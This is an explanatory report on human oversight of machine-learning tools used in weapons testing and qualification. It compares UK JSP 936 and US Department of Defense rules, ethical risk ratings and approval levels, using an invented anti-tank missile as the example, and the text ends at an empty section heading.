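# Human oversight of machine-learning tools used in weapons qualification and testing

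## How weapons are tested and where machine learning enters

Weapons testers collect and analyse evidence about whether and how well a weapon works, and whether its users can handle it safely. Armed forces rely on that evidence when they decide whether to buy a weapon in quantity and issue it to troops. The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, last updated in January 2026, gives the purpose of testing as understanding and improving military systems and assuring that they are safe and fit for use.

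Test organisations have begun to use machine learning, meaning software that engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, for parts of this work. Some models predict results that nobody measured. Others flag suspect readings in test data, or read and draft trial documents. All of them are test tools, meaning software that helps produce, check or report evidence about a weapon but is not part of the weapon. The weapon is the system under test. Human oversight of these tools consists of the duties of the people who choose them, check them and rely on their output. Those duties come mostly from general policy on defence AI, such as the UK directive JSP 936.

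### From developmental testing to acceptance

The United States divides weapons testing into developmental, operational and live-fire testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, defines each kind. Contractors and the government share developmental testing, which gives engineers feedback on a design before initial production. The government alone runs operational testing, to find out whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production. Live-fire testing assesses survivability and lethality by attacking a vehicle loaded for combat or firing a munition at a realistic target.

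Aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental and operational testing as separate phases, and had to pass the first before starting the second. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, an aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

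Qualification is the formal finding, from tests and analysis, that a design meets its stated requirements. In the United States it is mainly part of developmental testing, where testers check compliance with the specification and the contract. Acceptance into service is the later, broader decision that the armed forces will take the weapon and use it. Qualification does not guarantee acceptance, because a missile can meet its whole specification and still be too heavy or too slow to reload for the soldiers who carry it. The nearest American equivalents to acceptance are the decisions to begin full-rate production and to field the weapon. The British reform papers describe live acceptance testing of real equipment as the current approach but do not identify who signs for it. American rules are more explicit about signatures, so an American example shows the chain of signatures better.

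### One piece of evidence, from requirement to decision

An invented anti-tank missile serves as the example here. It must hit a moving tank at four kilometres at least nine times in ten, at any temperature down to −30 °C, and the evidence of interest is its hit rate in extreme cold. The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) governs such testing in all the US services.

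Testers join while others are still writing the requirement, to confirm that it is measurable and testable. The programme manager sets up an integrated test team, which then drafts a master plan covering the objectives, methods, resources and known limitations of the whole test programme. The largest and most critical programmes are on a central oversight list, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official outside the programme, must approve their plans. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (2020) still governs developmental testing, and it gives approval of the developmental part of the plan to the Under Secretary for research and engineering. Programmes off the list get approval within their own service. More programmes are now in this group, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the DOT&E list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal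 year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

The next step is a detailed plan for each trial. For the cold-weather firings, the service's operational test agency writes the plan, which sets out the location, the targets, the measurements and how the team will collect them. The agency answers to the head of the service, not to the programme manager. If the missile is on the oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan before the operational test can start. For a developmental trial, the programme manager and the test team write the plan, and the manager holds the readiness review.

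Once firing begins, the test lead records and signs any revision to the plan. DOT&E must agree to revisions for a listed programme, but a test lead who cannot reach its representatives in time may go ahead and inform them afterwards. If required data are missing or corrupted, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

The recordings then go to a data authentication group, which checks that the data are complete, accurate, consistent and representative of how the system performed. The group also investigates anomalies in the missile, the instruments and the data. Data that pass are marked, kept separate from unmarked data, and not changed afterward. The instruction mentions no individual signature at this step, so the mark in effect serves as one.

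The test agency and DOT&E's staff each analyse the results independently. The agency sends its report to the head of the service, the programme manager and DOT&E. For listed programmes, DOT&E also writes a report for the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees, among others. The Pentagon no longer issues public test reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). A major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has submitted its report on the initial operational test. The milestone decision authority, the senior official who authorises each new phase of a programme, decides whether to proceed.

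### Where the three tools enter

The 2024 instruction encourages testers to use new technology, including "modern predictive analytics tools using AI and machine learning". It does not specify where surrogates, anomaly detectors or document tools belong in the chain, so the positions given below follow from its general terms.

A surrogate is a fast statistical model that engineers fit to results from firings or from a slower simulation. For the missile, its inputs might be range, temperature, crosswind and target speed, and its output the probability of a hit. Once fitted, it can give an answer almost instantly for combinations that nobody has fired or simulated. Planners can use it early to choose which conditions deserve live shots. Its predictions matter more later, when analysts put them beside measured data. Under American rules, modelling results that stand in for operational or live-fire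 data are "results for record", and the model must be accredited (officially accepted for one stated use) before anyone relies on them, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The instruction's definition of modelling includes mathematical representations of a system, so on a plain reading it covers a surrogate used this way. The same document also uses "surrogate" for a stand-in for an enemy weapon or target.

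An anomaly detector is a model that flags test data departing from an expected pattern. Engineers typically train it on recordings from earlier successful trials, and it scores each new recording by how far it differs from them. It might flag a step in a pressure trace or a camera clock that runs a few milliseconds late. The data authentication group is its natural user, since that group already has the job of finding anomalies. The detector can help the group find odd traces, but people still have to decide whether each one means a broken sensor or a broken missile. The distinction matters because a sensor fault may justify setting the reading aside, while a missile fault has to count against the weapon.

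A document tool reads or drafts the paperwork of testing, usually with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It can be used at almost any step, from the first draft of a plan to the final report. The US Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) asked its staff to build one in its 2025 AI competition (Harris, 2025, *2025 ATEC AI Challenge to empower workforce to adopt Large Language Models*). The winning team's tool drafts a first version of the command's evaluation plan for a system. Bader (2026), one of the winners, writes in *Solving The Wrong Problem* that the tool worked well but the workflow behind the draft stayed the same, and that he came to doubt that drafting had been the right problem to solve.

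Machine-learning test tools can be useful even when the weapon itself contains no AI. ATEC's 2023 competition dealt with acoustic sensor data from munitions tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, and an ordinary artillery shell has no learning software in it. Conversely, testers may use only cameras and a spreadsheet in a trial of a drone that recognises its own targets. The National Academies study concerns AI in the weapon. It treats it as certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data, so someone must monitor, retrain and retest them, and it found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for doing so. The Department of Defense has a separate manual for testing AI-enabled systems, but AI test tools appear in the general instruction that applies to every weapon, so oversight of these tools is as much an issue for weapons without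 AI as for those with it.

### Why test organisations want them

Part of the appeal comes from the number of shots that live testing requires. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the missile hits at least nine times in ten, a test team needs 22 shots without a miss. (A missile with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would hit with all 22 shots about one time in ten, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.098.) Those 22 shots cover only one temperature. Repeating the test in hot and temperate conditions brings the total to 66 missiles, without varying the range or the target's speed.

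The head of ATEC accepts the criticism that opens *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026): "Testing costs too much and takes too long." Gaydon and Barrett object to running contractor, developmental and operational tests in sequence with little feedback before the final evaluation. Similarly, Air Force test officials told GAO that testers historically did not usually share findings until reports were signed, which delayed repairs.

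Major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, but it is unclear how much of the delay testing causes. GAO's auditors argue that tests often just reveal problems that began with unrealistic cost and performance assumptions. Faster prediction will not fix those assumptions. Programmes are still under pressure to test less. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered reduced test oversight and streamlined test requirements, and *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* (Mortin, 2026) describes organisations cutting back full-up system testing. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's new name for itself.) When a programme drops a live firing, it relies more on whatever method predicts the missing result.

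More money would not solve every problem with test ranges. The Ministry of Defence says that satellite surveillance now persistently undermines the security of outdoor trials, that too few weapons and platforms are available for live tests, and that UK ranges cannot easily reproduce a contested electromagnetic environment. It also expects routine live testing of many systems working together to become prohibitively expensive. ATEC has built digital models of its vehicle test ranges, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions in the models than on the real ranges, and can simulate weather that the real range does not have that day. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* also says modelling is valuable because it extends operational evaluations beyond live testing.

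Sensors now record more in each test than an evaluator can take in, and large amounts go unused, according to the mission statement of AAIDED, a group that analyses test data. Evaluators also spend their time reading hundreds or even thousands of incident reports. At Yuma, the Army is applying AI to decades of test records to automate slow analysis, according to Defence Blog's trade report *US Army turns to AI for faster test processes*. Old records do not always make good training material, though. *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2024), a briefing on research for DOT&E, describes data in a state unsuitable for AI, scattered across spreadsheets from different test phases with the links lost.

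Britain has acted on these motives through the Test and Evaluation Transformation Programme, a ten-year reform run by the Ministry of Defence's head office until 2030. The existing test estate includes fifteen ministry sites where the contractor QinetiQ manages test services. The programme includes a £30 million innovation fund. Planning and risk reduction came first, up to 2024, with pilot projects to follow. The programme aims to combine live trials with simulation and with data from exercises and operations, and to move from "evaluation for acceptance" to "evaluation for advantage". This means testing a weapon throughout its life, rather than only before acceptance, and using the results to help its users fight better with it.

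The Ministry of Defence sees significant potential for machine learning here, provided that people with the right skills can access the data, which are now held in separate silos. It also plans to help regulators deal with digital evidence. Acceptance is still required under this scheme. A rough prediction may be good enough to help a crew choose which tactic to try next, but if the same prediction is later used in an acceptance case, it has to meet a much higher standard, and somebody has to notice that its use has changed.

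### How a tool's error reaches the decision

A test tool can put a false statement into the evidence officials use to decide whether to accept a weapon. It does not injure anyone directly, because it does not fire or steer anything.

Suppose the invented missile hits only 70 per cent of the time at −30 °C, because its battery weakens in the cold, but the surrogate predicts 93 per cent because engineers fitted it mostly to shots in mild weather. Twenty-two live shots in the cold would almost certainly reveal the error, since a missile that poor would hit 22 times running only about once in 2,600 attempts. But the team adopted the surrogate to avoid firing 22 missiles. If it fires two as a check, there is a 49 per cent chance that both will hit, and the report will then show a comfortable pass supported by live tests. The milestone decision authority would conclude that the missile met the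 requirement, and soldiers would discover the problem when they used it in winter.

An anomaly detector can introduce errors earlier, before the results are analysed. If it misses a badly calibrated tracking camera and the authentication group trusts it, wrong miss distances enter the authenticated database, and the rules then keep them unchanged. The test agency and DOT&E analyse results independently, which guards against mistakes in the analysis but is weaker protection against mistakes in the data, because both would normally start from the same authenticated set. A false alarm that sends a sound missile back for redesign wastes money and time, but people tend to investigate a surprising failure more closely than a pass they were hoping for.

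A document tool's output can be false because it omits something. A test report might record a 95 per cent hit rate and add, under limitations, that the weapon was not fired below −10 °C. If a summary keeps the figure but omits the limitation, a true finding about milder weather becomes a false one about the whole temperature range, even though every number is correct.

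## Which policies cover a test tool

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have published a rule specifically for machine learning in weapons testing, so a test team has to work out which general policies apply to its tool. British policy covers all AI in defence except some low-risk uses. American policy on testing AI applies to the systems the department is buying, so a tool that testers use themselves is covered by other policies, mainly the one on modelling and simulation.

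### The status of JSP 936

The British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is internal defence policy and does not have the force of legislation. Part 1, the directive, is public in version 1.1 of November 2024. The ministry has kept Part 2, which contains guidance, internal.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks recommended good practice that staff still have to consider and apply as far as possible in their context. A team can decide that a "should" is impracticable for its tool, but only after considering it.

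In the cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply, even with the compulsory parts, should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A trials unit with unfinished paperwork is therefore in a tolerable position if it knows what is missing and has a plan, but not if it never noticed that its software counted as AI.

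The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, which for version 1.1 meant by November 2026. No newer public version had been found by early December. The ministry may still have reviewed the directive on time, since a review can leave the text unchanged, and the ministry could also revise its internal edition first.

The directive still appears to be the main text. The UK Ministry of Defence calls it the principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI in the department. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's commentary, the ministry's Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in early 2026 that builds on the directive, although the handbook's legal and ethical part was unfinished when he wrote. Further change is likely. The ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026),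 a June letter to all staff from the defence secretary and the most senior officers and officials, promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and further work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework. The letter does not mention JSP 936, so it is unclear whether they intend to revise it, replace it or leave it alone.

### What the directive covers

JSP 936 defines AI as "machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn from data how to do those tasks. The ministry adds a chart of typical techniques, from expert systems to large language models, and describes it as deliberately vague and incomplete, so a technique missing from the chart can still be in scope. Many surrogates, for example, are Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction it makes. These are not in the chart, but they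 learn from data much as the neural networks in the chart do, and a test team would struggle to argue that the policy covers only the neural networks.

The definition of software (paragraph 7) is also wide. It covers program code, operating procedures, all relevant data, and documentation such as specifications, test plans and user manuals. The scope includes both software inside equipment and "other digital information systems across Defence". That includes a surrogate on a trials unit's server, along with its training data and user manual. "Test plans" refers to plans for testing the software, so a plan for firing missiles does not become AI software just because it is a test plan.

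Some test tools fall under two policies. Where AI is a model, or a component of a conventional one, the ministry's modelling and simulation policy, JSP 939, may also apply, in which case staff must apply both (paragraph 9). The surrogate for the invented anti-tank missile is a likely candidate because it is built to imitate the missile's performance. Where the two policies differ, the team should resolve the discrepancy without undermining confidence in the AI (paragraph 10).

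The ministry's examples of what is in and out of scope (paragraph 11) do not include a test tool. The examples in scope are object recognition in surveillance, reinforcement learning in command and control, large language models in human-resources applications, and AI in decision-support tools. The examples out of scope are public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the risk from the resulting material is low. The human-resources example shows that software can be in scope even if it has nothing to do with weapons. The ministry also says that scope should follow existing risk management and should cover, in particular, items developed or bought to meet a specific defence need, and a tool that predicts missile hit rates clearly meets such a need.

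Paragraph 15 requires all ministry staff to apply the directive in every phase of a system's life, and it specifically names "trials units/organisations" among others. The more natural reading is that a trials unit has duties both when it tests weapons that contain AI and when it uses AI to test weapons, because the wording isn't limited to either role and the list also includes end users. However, the ministry may have listed trials units only because they test weapons that contain AI. The paragraph binds ministry staff, so the duties can apply to employees of QinetiQ, the contractor at British ranges, only through contracts.

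Once a tool is in scope, the team still has some say over how much work follows. It should apply JSP 936 in proportion to the maturity and nature of the AI (paragraph 16). It can also tailor requirements that its tool cannot meet, but it must then assess the risk and manage any extra risk (paragraphs 17 and 18). For example, if the missile surrogate depends on firing data from the 1990s and nobody can now establish how the range calibrated its cameras, the team cannot meet the directive's requirement for assured data provenance. To keep using the data, the team would have to work out how a calibration error could affect the predicted hit rate, and manage that risk for as long as it relied on the tool. The team should also bring AI that is already running, or that it is adapting to a new purpose, into line with JSP 936 as far as possible, and must tailor the requirements where it cannot (paragraph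 13).

Paragraph 136 gives only limited support for applying the directive to test tools. It says that plans should cover "tools, models and simulations used to create algorithms, data and/or develop assurance evidence", and a test tool does help to produce evidence. But the paragraph says "should" rather than "must", and it belongs to a passage on planning the development of an AI system, so the evidence it refers to is evidence about that AI. A conventional missile has no such plan. The paragraph is relevant when the missile contains AI, or when the test tool is itself the AI that engineers are developing. In the second case, the surrogate's plan should cover the slower simulation that generated its training data, which is sensible because the surrogate will learn any fault in that simulation. The argument that the directive covers test tools in general rests on paragraphs 7, 11 and 15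 and does not need paragraph 136.

Two duties then apply to almost any test tool. Staff must clearly identify an in-scope digital system as AI-based (paragraph 39), and documents or images that AI helped to produce must carry a statement saying so (paragraph 40). The directive's foreword includes such a statement: AI helped to produce the foreword and cover page, and people alone wrote and reviewed the rest. On a plain reading, a test report that relies on a surrogate's predictions needs one too, even if a person wrote all of it. If a product is high risk, the risk owner (the named person who accepts the risk of relying on the result) should have access to details of how its makers developed, used and assured the AI.

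### American rules follow the weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, appears from its title to be the nearest American equivalent. Its glossary defines an AI-enabled system as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that operates even partly using AI, which easily covers a test tool. But its statement of purpose limits the manual to systems that the department acquires, through either its standard acquisition system or a non-standard one such as missile defence. The procedures are for judging how effective, suitable, survivable and lethal such a system is. Those are properties of equipment that troops will use, and it makes little sense to ask how survivable a surrogate is.

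The manual could still cover a test tool if the Army bought it through an acquisition programme, as it might buy a large data-analysis system for its ranges, but the tool would then be the system under test in its own trial. A tool that testers build for themselves, like the plan-drafting assistant from ATEC's competition, does not come through such a programme. The department also left generative AI and reinforcement learning out of the manual until test procedures for them mature, so the manual would not cover a drafting assistant based on a language model for that reason either.

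The manual deals briefly with testers' own automation. It requires test organisations to use test automation "to the maximum extent possible" when they plan and run several kinds of software test. The paragraph with this requirement sets no conditions for checking the automation.

The guidance around the manual is also about AI in the system under test. Manual 5000.101 makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing guidance on testing "AI capabilities in DoD systems". *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the rules for buying software to a hypothetical AI targeting program. It concludes that those rules lack some of the AI-specific content needed for strong test planning, and that the program has to get the rest from that officer's test strategy framework and companion guides, which cover matters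 such as AI-specific metrics and the AI's operating conditions. This guidance is addressed to programs that are buying AI, but a team with a machine-learning test tool could borrow the methods, and probably should.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies even less directly to test tools. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A model that predicts hit rates does not use force. The manual requires test plans to satisfy the directive "when applicable", so a trial of an autonomous drone may have to comply with it whatever software the testers use to analyse the film.

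The rules that do apply to test tools are more general, and the most demanding are those on modelling. A programme that needs models or simulations to complement live data must follow DoD Instruction 5000.61 and DoD Manual 5000.102, which set out how to verify, validate and accredit them. The 2024 instruction on operational testing extends accreditation to weapons without AI. These rules depend on what people use a model for, not on whether its predictions come from a neural network or from equations of flight.

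The department's 2020 AI ethical principles underlie modelling policy and require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department applied them to both combat and non-combat functions, so they cover test tools. Two of the definitions in the manual's glossary suit testing well. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods and data sources can be audited. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested within them. A surrogate with an undocumented temperature range would fail to meet either definition. But the principles do not name an approver for a test tool or a document that its users must produce. The British approach is more concrete here, because in JSP 936 the ministry turned its similar principles into numbered duties that an auditor could check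 one at a time.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the department, with speed as its main theme. The memorandum treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to fielding AI, and creates a body that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also orders officials to include terms in AI contracts that permit any lawful use.

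The strategy made the existing rules less firm, though it did not create a rule for test tools or move the boundary between test tools and weapons. The department can waive the manual, the modelling policy and the ethical principles because they are its own policy. A departmental memorandum cannot remove the basic duties of operational and live-fire testing, which Congress wrote into law. For the missile, the operational test therefore has a firmer legal basis than the detailed rules for accrediting a surrogate that replaces some of the shots. A programme under pressure could seek relief from those accreditation rules first.

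### The three tools under both sets of rules

Surrogates are the best covered of the three tools. In Britain, a surrogate falls under JSP 936 and very likely JSP 939. In the United States, the accreditation rule applies once a surrogate's predictions replace operational or live-fire data. If planners use the surrogate only to choose live shots, only the general principles apply in the United States, while the British directive still applies in a lighter form. The same surrogate can therefore become subject to stricter rules when an analyst copies its output from a planning note into a results table.

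In Britain, an anomaly detector is in scope as a form of decision support, and the ministry's chart includes techniques that detectors commonly use, such as random forests and k-means clustering, which groups similar readings. American policy has few rules that apply to a detector. A detector could count as a model because it represents the missile's normal behaviour mathematically, but the accreditation rule hardly applies because the detector produces no result that stands in for a firing. The data authentication group remains fully responsible for checking the data, whether it reads the traces by eye or lets a detector sort them, but no specific rule sets how well the detector has to work.

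British policy also covers a purpose-built document tool. *Defence Equipment and Support* (Pollard, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes how the ministry's equipment organisation builds AI software with commercial tools, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and assures that use in line with the ministry's AI policy. In the United States, neither the manual nor the modelling policy fits a tool that drafts text. The main protection there is that officials still have to approve the plan and issue the report, even if a tool wrote the first draft.

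### Is a straight line AI?

The chart in JSP 936 lists linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, as an AI technique, and the ministry describes the technologies in the chart as "often classed as AI and hence within scope". Ballistics engineers fitted lines to firing data long before computers existed. Taken literally, the directive would require an analyst who adds a trend line to a spreadsheet to identify the spreadsheet as AI-based and start an ethical risk assessment. The analyst could argue that fitting a line falls outside the ministry's own characterisation of AI because it is arithmetic and does not normally require human intelligence, but the same argument would exempt a regression with fifty terms that replaces a whole season of firings.

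The missile example shows why the technique is a poor guide. Suppose testers fire only between −10 °C and +40 °C and record hit rates of 93 per cent at the cold end and 96 per cent at the hot end. A line through those two points predicts about 92 per cent at −30 °C, which would be a pass. The true rate there is still 70 per cent, and a neural network trained on the same shots would have no more information about the weak battery than the line does. The error comes from predicting outside the tested range and relying on the result.

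The most workable reading therefore uses risk and proportionality (paragraphs 11 and 16) to decide how much the directive requires. A trend line that illustrates a chart needs almost no oversight, but one that replaces the cold-weather shots needs the same care as any other surrogate. The same approach works for a simple alarm that flags readings more than three standard deviations from the average of earlier trials, since it too has learned two numbers from data. The ministry has not endorsed this reading in the public text, but it accepts that deciding which software is in scope takes some judgement (paragraph 12). American testers need this reading less. The US Department of Defense manual also counts "traditional linear models" among the models that AI-enabled systems may contain, but accreditation depends on use, so testers can assess whether a line can replace a shot without first deciding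 whether it is AI.

### An office assistant and a test report

The ministry gives Copilot as an example of software outside the directive, but only where the risk from the material it produces is low. Whether the directive applies therefore depends on what Copilot is used to write. A notice about car parking at the range would be outside it. If an engineer has Copilot condense forty pages of firing notes into a two-page summary for the test report, and the summary will support a decision to accept a missile, the directive applies. Omitting a limitation from that summary would do as much damage as the same omission by an expensive, purpose-built tool.

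Users of a tool outside the directive's scope are still responsible for security and for checking the output. It is less clear whether they must also label the output, because the duty to identify AI-based systems expressly applies to systems within scope, but the duty to label documents does not mention scope. A label takes only one sentence, so a test team would do well to add one either way.

The engineer probably decides all this alone, perhaps without realising there is anything to decide. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports on a freedom of information request which showed that the UK Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The request concerned policy documents, and test reports go through more formal review, but the AI assistants are of the same kind. The ministry's letter of June 2026 encourages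 all personnel to use AI, so such private decisions are likely to become more common. If the engineer forgets the label, a reviewer may have no way of knowing that the summary needs a closer look.

### A tool that belongs to the manufacturer

Manufacturers produce much of the evidence for qualification, and a manufacturer may use its own surrogate to produce it. The ministry then buys the missile and receives a report, but never acquires the surrogate. JSP 936 applies to capability development "where MOD requirements lead to the use of AI" (paragraph 13), but here the ministry required a missile and the company chose to use AI. The directive's rules on suppliers cover AI that the ministry obtains from them. The labelling duty arguably covers the report, but the directive binds ministry staff, who cannot label the report if they have not been told that AI was used. A project team can use the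 missile contract to require the manufacturer to disclose any surrogate and provide access to its data.

American accreditation rules handle part of this case better because they apply to a result regardless of who produced it. However, the rule for operational and live-fire results does not cover developmental testing, which qualification mainly relies on.

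## Ethical risk assessment and who must approve

If a test tool is within the scope of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its team to assess the ethical risks of using it, as it does for every other AI project in scope, including AI that steers drones. The assessment covers possible harms to people, and its result determines how senior the approver must be.

### The five principles

The assessment must address five ethical principles from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). This policy statement followed more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts.

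Human-centricity requires a team to identify everyone the AI affects and weigh the good effects against the bad. Responsibility requires identified people to answer for the outcome and have defined ways to control the AI. Understanding requires people to know enough about the AI for their own role, so a risk owner needs to know where a surrogate is unreliable but not how its code works. Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to act in advance against unintended biases and harms. Reliability requires evidence that the AI is reliable, robust and secure.

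Bias can arise in weapons trials. If a surrogate learns aiming errors from firings by tall, experienced soldiers, its predictions may be wrong for shorter recruits. The directive separates harm from a weapon's intended military effect (paragraph 55), so the risk assessment for a missile's surrogate counts an injury to the soldier who fires the missile as harm, but not the destruction of an enemy tank.

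The principles can conflict, and the ministry expects teams to balance them. For example, a neural network might predict the pressure in a rocket motor more accurately than a simpler model but be much harder for a safety engineer to question.

### From first questions to a rating

A team must carry out the assessment at the start of a project, and again when a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed (paragraph 86). Retraining a detector on another month of similar recordings probably would not require a new assessment. Using a planning surrogate's predictions as test results would require one, because people would then rely on the predictions for a different decision.

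The detailed method is in a toolkit in the directive's internal Part 2. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, helped produce public training cards that describe some of it. According to one card, *JSP 936*, the toolkit was not public when the card was written, although that might change. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no public copy.

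Another card, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, reproduces the five questions that open an assessment. The team describes what it wants to achieve, including any human decisions that the AI would replace, support or inform. It explains why it wants AI rather than another approach, who might gain or suffer, and where people will use the tool. Finally, it describes how the tool might fail and what the consequences would be, including those of misusing the tool or not using it at all.

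Teams do not need every answer at once, because they keep an evidence log and add to it as data arrive. The card also advises them to consider the risks of the activity before those of the AI. Live firing is dangerous, so each shot that a surrogate replaces spares the range crew a small risk, but an error in the surrogate may expose the soldiers who later use the missile to a larger one. The ministry accepted in 2022 that not using AI might sometimes be unethical, and a test team can fairly count the range crew's safety as a reason to use it.

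The team then combines the impact and likelihood of the risk into one overall rating for the use case (paragraph 88). The calculation follows JSP 892, the ministry's general policy on risk management. JSP 936 itself contains no scale for impact or likelihood and no formula for combining them.

The residual rating determines who must approve, not the inherent risk before any controls or the target the team hopes to reach. It measures how severe the risk is if the controls are in place and working as intended. Using the residual rating is sensible because the approver has to accept the risk that remains, and many tools used on weapons would look alarming without controls. But a team could also avoid senior scrutiny by adding controls on paper, since each one can lower the rating. The approver therefore needs evidence that the controls work. Paragraph 87 requires senior leaders to keep adequate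 and proportionate evidence for their risk decisions, with advice from qualified staff.

### The approval levels

The directive has five ratings and three levels of approval.

| Residual ethical risk | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
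| Moderate or minor | Oversight within the organisation concerned, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |

The Second Permanent Secretary is the senior official responsible for AI policy across defence. The Dstl-backed card omits the severe rating, so a team should take the levels from the directive. A high ethical rating can require very senior approval even when a project falls below the ministry's usual thresholds for cost and other risks. If the rating is major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology and get that choice agreed at the appropriate level (paragraph 28).

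After approval, the team must manage the risk for as long as the tool is in use, and must safely halt development or use if the risk becomes unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is occurring (paragraph 91). Switching off a faulty surrogate would not be enough, since its predictions may already be in signed test reports. The directive does not cover that case, but a careful team would keep a list of the reports that used each version of the surrogate.

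### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to make sure it governs its AI properly. The cards use an older title, AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 bodies with a RAISO, including Dstl, the nuclear weapons organisation AWE, and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys weapons.

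RAISOs must ensure that their organisation has working processes, trained staff and a way to escalate serious risks. When a team accepts more ethical risk for military effectiveness, the RAISO must ensure that someone identifies and manages that risk. The RAISO also submits the organisation's annual statement of AI ethical assurance, which auditable evidence must support. RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and the approval table does not mention them, although an organisation could give its RAISO a role in its own approvals.

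Every project must identify its RAISO, and the senior owner of a "medium or high risk" project must inform the RAISO about it (paragraph 104). Neither "medium" nor "high" is one of the five ratings, so a cautious team would treat "moderate" as medium and report every project rated above "minor".

The role matters most when one organisation passes a tool to another. If Dstl builds a surrogate and gives it to a trials team elsewhere, Dstl's RAISO must ensure that the recipients have set up proper accountability. The recipients' RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it (paragraph 102). If the surrogate comes from abroad, the RAISO must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

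### A surrogate that removes safety firings

This example and the two after it are invented, and their ratings are illustrations, not ministry decisions.

Suppose the safety programme for the anti-tank missile includes 40 firings to show that its launch motor will not burst beside the soldier. Pressure in the motor rises with temperature. A team proposes to fire 12 missiles and use a surrogate model to predict the peak pressure for the other 28.

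The soldier who fires the missile and anyone nearby could be killed if the safety case relied on the surrogate's prediction of a safe pressure for an old motor on a hot day, and the real pressure was more than the casing could withstand. Even the 40 firings in the original plan, if none burst, would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the burst rate is below about 7 per cent. Twelve firings without a burst would show only that it is below about 22 per cent. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on the margin between the motor's pressure and the strength of its casing, and after the cut to 12 firings, most of those pressures would be predicted rather than measured.

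To limit the risk, the team could test its 12 missiles at the extremes of temperature and motor age, and forbid predictions outside that range. Engineers who did not build the surrogate could compare its predictions with results from firings not used to train it. The team could also agree in advance to restore the cancelled firings if any measured pressure fell outside the predicted band.

Without controls, the risk could reasonably be rated severe. The controls make an accident less likely, but a burst motor would injure the soldier just as badly, so the illustrative residual rating is major. Approval would then come from a defence-level body such as the Investments Approvals Committee. If the team later dropped its promise to restore firings, the rating would depend on a control that no longer existed, and the team should reassess the risk.

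### A detector that sorts telemetry

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios back in flight. Suppose a season of trials produces 400 telemetry recordings, and a detector ranks them so that an engineer who will read all 400 can start with the strangest.

If the detector gave a low rank to a recording of a sticking fin, the engineer might be reassured and read it carelessly. The missile would then enter service with the fault, which could harm soldiers. As controls, the team could prevent the detector from deleting or altering recordings, have the engineer sign for each one, and plant a few known faults near the bottom of the list to check that the engineer notices them. The illustrative rating is minor because the engineer still reads every recording and the detector changes only the order. The organisation could delegate approval to the trials unit's normal process.

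The risk is higher if the engineer runs short of time and reads only the top 50 recordings and a random tenth of the rest. A single faulty recording among the other 350 would then have a 90 per cent chance of going unread. The sample is better at exposing a detector that fails repeatedly, since if 20 of the 350 were faulty, the engineer would open at least one almost nine times in ten. The risk of this use looks moderate, or major if the recordings support a safety claim. Raising the rating from minor to moderate might not change the approver, because both ratings are on the same level of the table, but the RAISO should now hear about the tool.

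### A language model that summarises trial reports

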